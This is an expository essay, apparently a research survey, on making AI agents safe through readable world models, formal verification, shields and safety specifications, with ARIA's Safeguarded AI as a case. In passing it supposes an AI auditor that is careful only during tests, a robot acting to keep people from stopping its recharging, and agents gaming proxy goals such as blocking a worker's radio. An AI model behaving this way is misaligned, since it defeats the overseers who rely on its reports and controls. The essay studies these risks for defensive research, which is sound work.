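A proof of this kind doesn't show that the model fits the world. The Riemann hypothesis is about mathematical objects, so once the definitions are right, they don't have to match anything else. The warehouse theorem is that no robot on the long route will touch a worker if the warehouse behaves as these 3,000 entries and 12,000 links describe. The whole world model is part of that statement, so people cannot trust the result after reading twenty lines. Suppose the model has a fence along the long route, but somebody left a gate open in the real fence. A worker could then walk through the gate even though every step of the proof is valid.

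Tools could reduce how much of the world model people have to compare with reality. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, and the Riemann proof uses only three standard ones. A similar tool could list the entries that a safety proof uses. If the proof used 200 of the 12,000 links, engineers could concentrate on those. But the proof would also depend on the absence of other links, such as one from "gate" to "worker's position", and a list of the links it used wouldn't show which missing links it relied on.

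Engineers can test the links only by observation, which gives weaker results than proof. To be 95% confident that a link fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 200 links, they need about 600,000 trials, in conditions like those in which the robot will operate.

### AI systems as auditors

AI systems could do much of the reading that people have no time for. An assistant could compare each entry with sensor records, or check each of the 4.5 million pairs of entities for a missing link. At one second per pair, a thousand copies would finish in 75 minutes. But the assistant would itself be an opaque network, so people would be relying on its judgements about the legible model without being able to read how it reached them.

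How much people have to trust a tool that inspects the model depends on what it gives them. If it finds a sequence of events in the model that ends in a collision, anyone can replay the sequence. If it writes a proof, a separate program can check it. Sutherland ran the checks on the Riemann proof with the help of Claude Code, an AI assistant from Anthropic, whose AI had also helped find the proof. The verdicts came from independently written checkers, and many other people repeated the work, so the check was not circular.

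A report that the assistant has read everything and found no errors gives people nothing of this kind to check. Even a proof can mislead people who don't look at what it proves. The Xena post examines a large release of mathematics papers by OpenAI, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader told only that a paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that its main theorem was proved. An error in a definition could mislead people in a similar way. If the warehouse model's definition of a collision left out contact with a crouching worker, an assistant told to prove the robot safe might prove only that it avoids the collisions the definition covers.

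People can plant errors in the world model to test the assistant that audits it. Suppose engineers secretly change 100 links, and the assistant finds 95 of them along with 38 genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the model had about 40 and the assistant missed two. But genuine mistakes may be harder to find, because some cancel out and leave the forecasts correct, such as the wrong length and speed for the short route. An assistant that could tell a test from a real inspection might also be careful only during tests. A second assistant would help less than it seems to if similar training made both miss the same errors.

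Engineers need less trust in an assistant if they use it to show them where to look, as people used the note about unusual apartments. If it flags 50 links, they can examine all of them, then draw a random sample from the 11,950 it passed. If they check 300 of those and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed links are wrong, though that could still be more than a hundred links.

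## Proposals to build the agent on a world model people understand

Designers could build or retrain an agent around a readable world model, rather than inspect a finished agent in which one part is readable and several are opaque. Ruthenis (2023) argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that people could align an advanced AI this way even if they could read and edit its world model but not its plans or values. Alignment here means that the AI reliably pursues what people intend.

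The argument starts from the difficulty of stating a goal. People care about abstract things, such as a worker's health, but designers usually have to reward something a machine can measure. The warehouse robot's penalty for collisions might depend on a bump sensor, which would not react if the robot knocked a shelf onto the worker. If people can find an entry in the world model for whether the worker is hurt, designers can attach the penalty to that instead.

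### Four ways to use a readable model

Ruthenis suggests several ways to proceed from there.

| What people do with the world model | What happens to the opaque parts |
|---|---|
| Retrain the agent to pursue a concept found in the model | training redirects them |
| Keep only the model and train a new policy on it | a new network replaces them |
| Keep only the model and write a search procedure by hand | readable code replaces them |
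| Keep only the model and use it without an agent | people make the decisions |

None of these involves reading the agent's original values or plans. One commenter objected that two agents with the same concepts and different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis agreed, and replied that knowing what a paperclip is does not make anyone want to maximise paperclips. So the essay claims that people who can choose the agent's goal do not need to discover it, not that a world model reveals an agent's decisions. Similarly, an engineer who sets $w$ to 2,000 in a planner they wrote does not have to infer $w$ from the robot's behaviour.

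Retraining gives people the least control. They would know that training had rewarded the right concept, but not whether the network now pursues it. The old agent's values cannot distort a new policy, but the new policy is still a trained network, and the Pong agents showed that such a network can learn a shortcut based on a correlation that an accurate model of the game would also contain.

A hand-written search over the model would leave the fewest opaque parts. Ruthenis thinks a general search procedure is probably fairly simple, since most of the knowledge is in the world model. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) works out a design of this kind. Its world model learns only to predict observations. One program finds the human operator in that model, and another infers what the operator wants. A hand-coded search then looks for actions whose predicted results the operator would value.

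The inference weighs each possible utility function $U$, which scores sequences of states, roughly by

$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr[\text{a random policy does at least as well as the operator, judged by } U]}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. A goal gains weight if it is simple and if the operator pursues it well. Suppose that one random policy in 1,000 does as well as the operator at staying healthy. For a more elaborate goal, with exceptions for holidays, the figure is one in a million, but its program is 15 bits longer. The elaborate goal gains a factor of 1,000 for competence and loses a factor of $2^{15}$, or 32,768, for length, so the simple goal ends up about 33 times as likely.

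This deals with part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. It gives little weight to the explanation that people want the opposite of what they achieve, because they would have to be extremely incompetent. But the operator is perfectly competent at the goal of doing exactly what the operator does, so only the length of that goal lowers its weight.

The design also brings back some opaque parts. The search needs learned shortcuts to run efficiently, and the post warns that these may come to pursue goals of their own. One contributor came to see goals that arise inside learned parts as the main problem with the approach. The program that looks for the operator would also need to identify all the computations that a neural world model is running, and the post says it is unclear, even in principle, how to do this.

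### What the model would have to be like

All four uses assume that the world model is a separate part of the AI, that its concepts match human ones, and (unless people use it without an agent) that it contains a suitable goal.

Ruthenis admits that the evidence for a separate module is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but it did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome. If the model had kept its facts about Rome in a single store, the change would have worked in both directions. That model was much weaker than today's, and Ruthenis expects more capable AI to need a unified world model. For example, an AI that plays chess and argues with people can keep separate models for the two tasks until an opponent argues with it during a game. The argument may distract the opponent, and the AI will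 predict their moves better if it connects its model of the argument to its model of the game.

A unified model would also be easier to read. The planner and the other parts of the AI all have to use its concepts, so Ruthenis expects those concepts to share a format. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole model without decoding each concept separately. Ruthenis sees no reason to expect a common format in the AI's values and habits, and so considers the world model the easiest target that would be sufficient.

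These arguments apply mainly to the model's store of concepts. Ruthenis distinguishes this from the engine that runs simulations, which is harder to read. People who imagine walking through a dark forest may feel afraid and start to expect dangerous animals. If an AI's learned reactions influence its simulations similarly, people could understand every concept in its model and still be unable to follow how it reached a forecast.

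Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis for the match with human concepts. The hypothesis holds that useful concepts are largely features of the world, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. One commenter replied that a world model can divide the same world in many ways, such as by grouping people by job or by ethnicity. Several concepts may then roughly match one human concept, and which of them the AI has learned depends on its training. In the warehouse, "the worker is safe" might match "the worker has no injury", "nobody has reported an injury" or "nothing has touched the worker". These agree on almost every ordinary day, but a robot that pursues "nobody has reported an injury" could succeed by blocking the worker's radio.

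Ruthenis accepted that "human values" may be too muddled to have one clear match, but thought that other goals should be more concrete. Examples are corrigibility, which is a willingness to let people correct or shut down the AI, and doing what the person giving an instruction means. Ruthenis said the rest of the objection amounts to denying the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the essay assumes.

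Another commenter was confident that world models would have readable concepts for objects such as chairs, but not for values. Many methods seem able to find objects, whereas inferring values from behaviour leaves too many possibilities open. In reply to a similar objection, Ruthenis said that an advanced AI has to learn complicated concepts anyway, including those of human psychology, to predict the world well. A different commenter pointed out that even small language networks have an easily identified signal for whether a text is happy or sad. This is a real finding about an abstract concept, but the signal is far from a safe goal, since someone can sound delighted about a thing that is harming them.

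A goal also has to keep applying when the world model changes. Designers could link the two, so that when the AI revises its concept of a human being, it also works out which beings its moral goals now cover. *Value generalisation theory of change* explains why this is harder than revising a scientific concept. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special force. An AI told to avoid human suffering can't discard "suffering" if the concept stops being useful for prediction. It has to extend the concept to new cases, which involves moral choices that observation does not settle. People who can read the world model would see when such a choice arises, but they would still have to make it.

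### A symbolic model without an agent

Ruthenis's 2025 *Research Agenda* proposes building only the world model, to avoid the problem of goals. People would use it to find, for example, ways to enhance human intelligence or to align later AI systems. Nothing in it would choose actions, so there would be no values or policy to read.

The plan is to compress a large and varied set of data into the shortest possible description, written in a language people can read, such as Python. The description may define new concepts, but each definition adds to its length. A neural network counts as a very long definition because every parameter must be written out. If a network with a million parameters needs 16 million bits and a chain of simple definitions does the same job in 2 million, the compression process will select the chain. Ruthenis expects the world to have enough structure for such a chain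 to exist, with each step simple once the reader knows the earlier ones.

The work has three parts. The first is learning abstractions from suitable data, which Ruthenis considers highly tractable. The second is recognising a known abstraction in unfamiliar data, such as a familiar object seen from a new angle. This did not yet have a formal theory in 2025. The third is automatically dividing raw data into suitable sets, for which Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas.

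Several commenters doubted that a powerful model could do without an agent. One argued that there are endless things to discover, even about the wrinkles in shirts, so something has to want certain answers to decide what to study. Ruthenis replied that people could provide this direction by choosing the data and asking the questions. Another commenter pointed out that the world contains agents, so an accurate model has to represent them, and a simulated agent might try to influence the people running the simulation. Ruthenis would begin with data on physics or biology that contain no agents. The commenter answered that people's choices affect even those data.

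Another objection is mathematical. Shane Legg showed in 2006 that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex model need not be tangled. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but readers can find the article they want.

A more practical objection is that building a powerful and interpretable AI takes many hours of skilled work, while developers can improve an opaque one by adding computing power. A critic of the programme argued that opaque systems would therefore stay ahead until AI could automate the research. Ruthenis answered that only the final reading would need people, and that this would take very little work compared with scaling up a language model.

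Progress in AI has since weakened the objection. Ruthenis expected that once the problem was fully formal, AI systems specialised in mathematics could do years of work in almost no time. AI has helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in November 2026. But a theorem prover still needs a precise statement to prove, and two of the programme's three parts did not have one in 2025. Automated research also speeds up work on opaque systems.

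If the programme succeeded, someone could still attach a planner to the model. One commenter warned that any advance in prediction might end up in an agent trained by trial and error, and Ruthenis agreed that the most powerful compression methods should not be published openly. In Wiblin's interview, Yoshua Bengio says that his talks had focused on predictors with no agency or hidden goals, and agrees that his "Scientist AI" is more compatible with agency than people had realised.

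### Objectives written by the designers

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would give the agent an explicit objective from the start. His design has a world model, a planner that searches for actions, and a cost module that scores the predicted states. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the agent or a breach of a fixed rule. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so it does the job of a value function. In simplified form, the planner chooses

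$$a^{*}_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,\mathrm{IC}(s_t) + \mathrm{TC}(s_t)\,\big]$$

where $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $s_t$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $t$, $\mathrm{IC}$ is the intrinsic cost and $\mathrm{TC}$ is the critic's estimate.

In slides for a talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In later slides, LeCun (2026) described a search for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". AMI Labs, the company he now chairs, lists controllable and safe systems among its aims.

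The separate modules do not make the world model legible. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says the model should predict in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details. The system learns this representation, so nobody assigns meanings to its parts. People could read a hard-wired rule against hurting the worker, but it works only if the system can recognise a hurt worker in an unlabelled vector of numbers.

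Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, criticises the objective itself. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests penalising the agent for equivalents of hunger, pain and a lack of novelty. A robot penalised for a low battery has a reason to make sure that people can't stop it from recharging. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as pleasure at human joy, but does not explain how to program them.

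Byrnes tries to fill in this step. People could rate video frames on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A network would learn to predict the ratings, and designers would then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. An AI with this cost might strap people into beds and give them a constant supply of heroin. The people would seem happy and might thank the AI, so the frozen network could give the scene the highest rating. Byrnes does not say that this outcome is certain, and he acknowledges that LeCun may have had a different method in mind.

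More generally, the frozen network and the critic both have to evaluate situations unlike those in their training, and the planner searches for plans they score well. Suppose all the available plans are equally good, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the critic will overrate the plan it scores best by about 15 if there are 10 plans, 32 if there are 1,000, and 49 if there are a million. A more thorough search therefore makes the same critic's estimate of the chosen plan less reliable.

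One commenter pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's latent state, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this might help the frozen network generalise but would make it harder to train, because people would have to rate states they could not read. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its states may change while the hard-wired cost stays the same. Another commenter suggested letting the world model change slowly enough for people to keep up, and training separate networks to translate its states into text. People would have to check the translation networks too, since these are also learned. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes further changes to the architecture.

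Byrnes does see a benefit in separate modules, because engineers know where the world model and the critic are and what each one does, even if the contents of both are unreadable. He also says that if people could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could compare the agent's motives with what the designers intended, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. That would require reading the agent's values, which a legible world model does not make readable.

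In July 2026, Byrnes named AMI Labs among the groups whose approach he considers dangerous. He points out that in most such designs, a part of the reward that has never been triggered does not affect the AI's current goals. For example, if the warehouse robot has never hit anyone, its critic has learned nothing from collisions, even though the hard-wired cost includes them. A penalty for unfamiliar plans would help, but Byrnes expects developers to lower it because they want AI that comes up with new ideas.

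Guardrails may answer part of this criticism. A planner can accept a serious drawback in exchange for a large benefit, but it has to reject any plan that it predicts will break a fixed constraint. That could be enough for a warehouse robot with a speed limit and a few routes. A constraint on something as abstract as manipulation is much harder to enforce, because the system needs a reliable way to recognise manipulation in predicted states.

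### Preferences inside the model

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, puts an agent's preferences in the same probabilistic model as its beliefs. The designers state which observations the agent should prefer by giving them a high probability. The agent then chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy,

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(o \mid C)\big] \;-\; \text{expected information gain}$$

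where $o$ stands for the observations the agent predicts under the plan and $P(o \mid C)$ is the probability that its preferences $C$ give them. The first term favours plans that lead to preferred observations, and the second favours plans that teach the agent something.

Someone who can read the whole model can therefore read the preferences too. This is an advantage over a world model that only predicts, but it comes from including values in what people read. Predicting the agent's decisions also requires accounting for the information gain. The warehouse robot with $w$ = 2,000 gives the short route a score of −60 and the long one −50. If it is unsure about the short route, and what it would learn there is worth 15 seconds of delay, the short route's score rises to −45 and the robot takes it. An inspector who knew the forecasts and $w$ but overlooked this term would wrongly predict the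 long route.

AXIOM, which researchers at the company VERSES introduced in 2025, uses active inference to learn simple video games within 10,000 steps, without deep neural networks. It describes each image as a set of objects with positions, colours and shapes, and learns simple linear rules for how they move. Another part of the model learns when an object switches from one rule to another, for example when a ball bounces, and which events bring points. The planner simulates many sequences of actions and compares them by expected reward and information gain.

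Of the agents described here that learn to predict their world, AXIOM comes closest to being readable throughout. It learns its rules and its links between events and points, but people can inspect each one. Its only goal is to score points, so a game that awards them for the wrong thing, as Kangaroo did for punching monkeys, would mislead AXIOM too. Its games also contain only a few objects. In a larger world, it would need to learn many more rules, and people would have to follow their combined effects through every plan the search compares.

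## Which parts must be covered to support a safety claim

Few agents are as readable as AXIOM, but people may not have to read a whole agent before they rely on it. How much they have to read depends on what they want to claim. Showing that a warehouse robot represents a worker requires reading much less of the agent than showing that the robot will never hit the worker.

| Safety claim | What people must understand | What someone must check | What needs a constraint |
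|---|---|---|---|
| The agent represents a hazard | the hazard's entry in the world model | whether the entry tracks the real hazard | nothing |
| A given plan stays within bounds | the bounds and the world model's assumptions | the current state and the forecasts for that plan | the agent's movements, so that they follow the plan |
| The agent will never execute a forbidden action | the definition of "forbidden" | the filter that blocks such actions, and the world model if the definition mentions consequences | every path from the policy to the motors |
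| The agent will pursue acceptable ends in new situations | its values and how they extend to new cases | the world model, search and policy | later changes to any of these parts |

To show that an agent represents a hazard, people need to examine only the encoder and the world model. Wang and colleagues recommend looking for the hazard in the agent's internal state and changing that state to see the effect, much like the two tests of neuron descriptions. The robot with $w$ = 1,000 could pass both tests and still hit the worker about once in 50 deliveries.

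An engineer can check a single plan without knowing how the planner found it. But the robot still has to carry out the plan, and a safe plan can fail if the brakes respond late.

Some forbidden actions can be recognised without a world model. For example, a speed limiter can enforce "never drive faster than 1 metre per second". But "never hit the worker" forbids a consequence, so a filter that enforces it has to forecast what each action will lead to.

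A claim that an agent will pursue acceptable ends in new situations depends on every part of the agent. Nobody can list every harmful action in unforeseen situations, so people would have to know what the agent values and how those values apply to unfamiliar cases. They can read some of the agent's incentives from a causal diagram, but only if the trained network pursues the objective shown in the diagram.

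All four claims apply to one version of the system under stated conditions. Wang and colleagues point out that a new encoder can invalidate earlier checks of the latent state, and that changing the cost function can reorder the agent's plans. An engineer who had approved a robot would have to recheck whatever a later update affected.

### Guarantees for an agent nobody can read

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how people could support claims about plans and forbidden actions without reading the agent. The approach adds a safety specification and a verifier to a world model. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. The verifier proves that the agent meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

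The verifier can prove before deployment that the agent meets the specification for every input, or it can examine each output during operation and let through only those it approves. Either way, the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". But Dalrymple and colleagues say that people must be able to trust the world model, so it should ideally be interpretable.

They rank ways of making a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The warehouse examples here are invented.

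| Level | World model | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | a policy trained on recorded trips |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | a network that predicts camera images |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust | a program that proposes many causal graphs of the warehouse |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | one graph that engineers have checked entry by entry |
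| 4 | models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | a model of braking derived from mechanics |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | a proof that the software never requests more than 1 metre per second |

One system can combine several levels, using stronger models for its machinery and weaker ones for its dealings with people. Full human auditing begins at Level 3 and would already be difficult for a model with thousands of entities.

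Dalrymple and colleagues also consider making the policy readable instead and proving things about it directly. They suggest that a readable world model may often be easier to build, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Go fits this pattern, since its rules are short and nobody can fully explain KataGo's evaluations. But they treat which approach is easier in a given domain as an empirical question.

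A safety specification also differs from an open-ended reward in that it must be possible to satisfy completely, whereas an agent can usually get a little more reward. This removes the pressure to keep optimising. For example, a route with a 0.5% risk of collision meets a 1% limit as fully as a route with no risk.

Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to check. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least a known limit on how much the tests leave uncovered. A formal proof is acceptable even if it is too long to read, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

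This limits the argument about opposite decisions but does not refute it. Reading the world model is still not enough, because the guarantee also needs a specification, a verifier and some way to enforce the result. But people do not necessarily have to read the agent's values and search as well. If a filter blocks every unacceptable action, the agent can choose only among the actions that remain, whatever its values and search are.

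The guarantee rules out certain actions but doesn't establish what the agent is trying to do. An agent with bad values will look for the action that best serves those values within what the specification permits. The specification therefore has to be much more complete for such an agent than for one that mostly wants what people want.

### A rule for the warehouse robot

Suppose engineers add a rule that blocks any route with a predicted chance of collision above 1%. If the world model predicts a 2% chance for the short route, the rule blocks that route regardless of what the robot values or how it searches.

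| Robot | Choice without the rule | Choice with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ = 0 | short | long |
| $w$ = 1,000 | short | long |
| $w$ = 2,000, compares both routes | long | long |
| $w$ = 2,000, takes the first route under a minute | short | long |
| rewarded for hitting the worker | short | long |

An inspector can now predict the route without knowing $w$. One rule is enough to make the decision legible because there are only two routes. If 50 routes met the limit, the inspector would know the robot would take one of them, but would need the values and the search to predict which one.

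Suppose that a forklift often crosses the long route but is missing from the world model. The real chance of a collision there is 5%, but the forecast is still zero. The proof stays valid, as it did with the open gate in the fence, and the rule sends every robot along the long route. For a robot with $w$ = 1,000, which would otherwise have taken the short route, the rule raises the risk of a collision from 2% to 5%.

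*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a very similar failure. A delivery robot trains mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the agent has enough data about it.

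The wording of the rule matters too. If the engineers had limited the average risk to 1% instead of the risk of each trip, the robot could take the short route on half its trips. Even with a limit on each trip, a robot that always took the full 1% risk would have a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 trips. To keep the chance of any collision below 1% over 1,000 trips, the limit for each trip would have to be about 0.001%.

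### How errors in the model reduce confidence

A world model can also be wrong in small ways that nobody notices. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. Suppose the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the agent meets the specification within the model for $n$ steps. People should then believe that it will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

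$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

| Steps | Confidence if $\epsilon$ = 0.001 | Confidence if $\epsilon$ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, confidence that no error has occurred falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. A robot that makes one decision per second reaches that point in less than 17 minutes.

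The 37% is a minimum because the bound counts every error as if it might lead to a collision, and many errors do no harm. But $\epsilon$ has to hold for the plans the agent actually chooses, and Wang and colleagues warn that a planner tends to favour plans whose results the model predicts too optimistically. An error rate measured on ordinary trips may therefore be too low for the trips an optimising planner selects.

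Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people could deploy an agent for a limited time, then switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each proof is easier because it covers fewer steps, but errors still accumulate across periods unless someone uses the breaks to find out where the model has gone wrong. If confidence is about 90% for each period of 100 steps, it is about 37% for ten periods together.

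### Shields and their explanations

Shielding is an established technique of this kind in reinforcement learning. A shield is a filter that lists the safe actions in each state, and the agent may choose any of them. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a program calculates one. It needs a world model with a finite number of states, and a specification such as "never collide". For each state $s$ and action $a$, it works out the risk of breaking the specification within $h$ steps:

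$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

Here $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from the next state $s'$ in the remaining steps. The shield blocks an action if its risk is above a threshold that people have chosen.

Suppose the warehouse robot approaches a blind corner, and there is a 10% chance that the worker steps out. If the worker does, the robot will hit them 30% of the time when it has kept its speed, however hard it brakes, and 2% of the time when it has slowed down. The risk of a collision is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% for keeping its speed and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% for slowing down. With a threshold of 1%, the shield blocks the robot from keeping its speed. If every action exceeded the threshold, Rieder and colleagues' shield would allow only the least risky one.

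The calculation that produces the shield doesn't use the agent's reward, value function or policy. But the finished shield is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions, almost as hard to understand as the policy, so Rieder and colleagues turn it into decision trees that people can read in stages.

In one of their examples, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and the driver asks why it may not keep its speed. One tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are safe and others are not, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. Another shows that only braking is safe at less than 5 metres. A third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle after the next step, and even braking from there would end in a collision within two steps.

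The researchers tested the method on a simulated highway with a threshold of zero, so that the shield allowed no risk at all.

| Highway | Entries in the shield | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the tree that classifies situations | Average nodes in a tree of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
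| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The trees that classify situations match the shield exactly. The largest shield took about 50 seconds to calculate on a laptop. The method also worked on grids of slippery ice with holes and on an aircraft that had to stay near the centre line while taxiing. On the aircraft task, it reduced shields of about 1,100 entries to trees of 33 nodes or fewer.

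Splitting the explanation helped most when the car could change its speed, because with fixed speeds one tree for the whole shield was already small. The results also depend on the facts available to the trees. People can supply useful ones, such as the distance to the nearest hole in the ice, but the researchers want to automate this step.

Rieder and colleagues measured the trees' explainability by counting nodes and have not yet tested the trees on users. A 57-node tree is larger than any set of rules that Lage and colleagues gave their participants, although a driver who asks about one situation has to follow only one path through it. The trees also explain only the shield, so if the shield allows every action in some situation, they don't show which one the policy will choose.

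A shield can make an agent look safer than its own decisions are, as separate safety rules did for the self-driving car that stopped for a cyclist. Wang and colleagues add that a shield can fail when the planner does if both rely on the same camera or the same internal state. If the camera misses the worker, the planner chooses the short route and the shield does not block it.

### Open worlds and incomplete rules

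Critics of guaranteed safety can still accept proofs. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but complains that many papers "substantially over-claim". The main doubt is whether anyone can build a good enough world model and specification.

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

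They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the warehouse robot has made only 40 trips on the long route, all without a collision. The best guess may be that the route is safe, but at 95% confidence the chance of a collision could still be as high as 7%. A verifier that uses this upper limit would reject the long route until the robot had made about 300 trips without a collision. Since the verifier also rejects the short route, the robot would have to wait, or people would have to collect the data in some safer way. This would protect against the forklift, but the robot would deliver nothing for a while.

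Another reply is that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because the most worrying AI systems are those that can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This is only partly convincing, because a guarantee needs accurate forecasts for every course of action the agent might take, while a dangerous plan needs them for only one. People might also be unable to read or verify the AI's accurate model.

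Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This helps, but some assumptions are much easier to check than others. If a fence separates the robot from the worker, safety depends on the fence, whereas a proof about the warehouse may depend on thousands of links in the world model.

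People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They propose describing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

For example, the warehouse model could assume only that the worker may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and needs one second and 0.75 metres to stop. The worker can cover 2 metres in that second, so the robot has to start braking when they are 2.75 metres apart. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second with the same brakes, a gap of 0.75 metres is enough. In either case the robot will have stopped before they touch, whatever the worker intends. The guarantee no longer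 applies if the worker runs, because the set of movements the model covers does not include running.

This approach suits physical safety because the set of possible movements is easy to describe and the robot can remain useful while allowing for all of them. It works less well for an AI that gives advice. If the listener may react in any way, almost any advice could do harm, so the verifier would reject nearly all of it. To allow useful advice, the model has to rule out some reactions, which requires the knowledge of human behaviour that the set was meant to make unnecessary.

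Advice also shows how hard specifications are to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead say that the chatbot must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. But checking that rule would require reading the chatbot's beliefs, so the agent's opacity would be a problem again.

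Replacing "harm" with something easier to measure, such as reported injuries, would again let the robot satisfy the rule by blocking the worker's radio. A rule can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues note that a cost based only on collisions may ignore spills, dropped objects and excessive force. A robot that obeys the 1% rule could still block a fire exit every night, because the rule covers only collisions.

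In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole system. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a person, even though nobody has a precise definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They also suggest using rules that are stricter than necessary, and using AI systems to propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two specifications conflict. A specification could even use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. People would then have to check whether the network for "harm" recognises harm, just as they have to check a label in the world model.

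Some useful specifications avoid most of these problems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. For this, people need to agree on a list of sequences, but they don't have to define harm in general.

Monitoring the world model while the agent operates adds further protection. If a forklift appears where the model has none, the system can hand control to a backup. The backup has to suit the situation, because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. The system must also detect the problem early enough for the backup to work. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a world model helped detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, but they stress that detecting a problem does not show that the system can recover from it.

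### ARIA's change of course

The best-known attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

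In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained why the programme had cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work. General AI models had improved faster than expected, and he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The programme would put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs.

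Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved £18 million to these tools. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids and waterworks.

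The programme still intends to work on guarantees for physical systems, and this change doesn't show that they are impossible. But the programme will start with software, where the world model is easiest to get right. A proof about software concerns the code itself, which engineers can inspect directly. In an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. The model can still leave something out, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

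Ammann expects other fields to need a different standard. In climate science or epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, researchers may have to aim to show that a model is consistent rather than correct.

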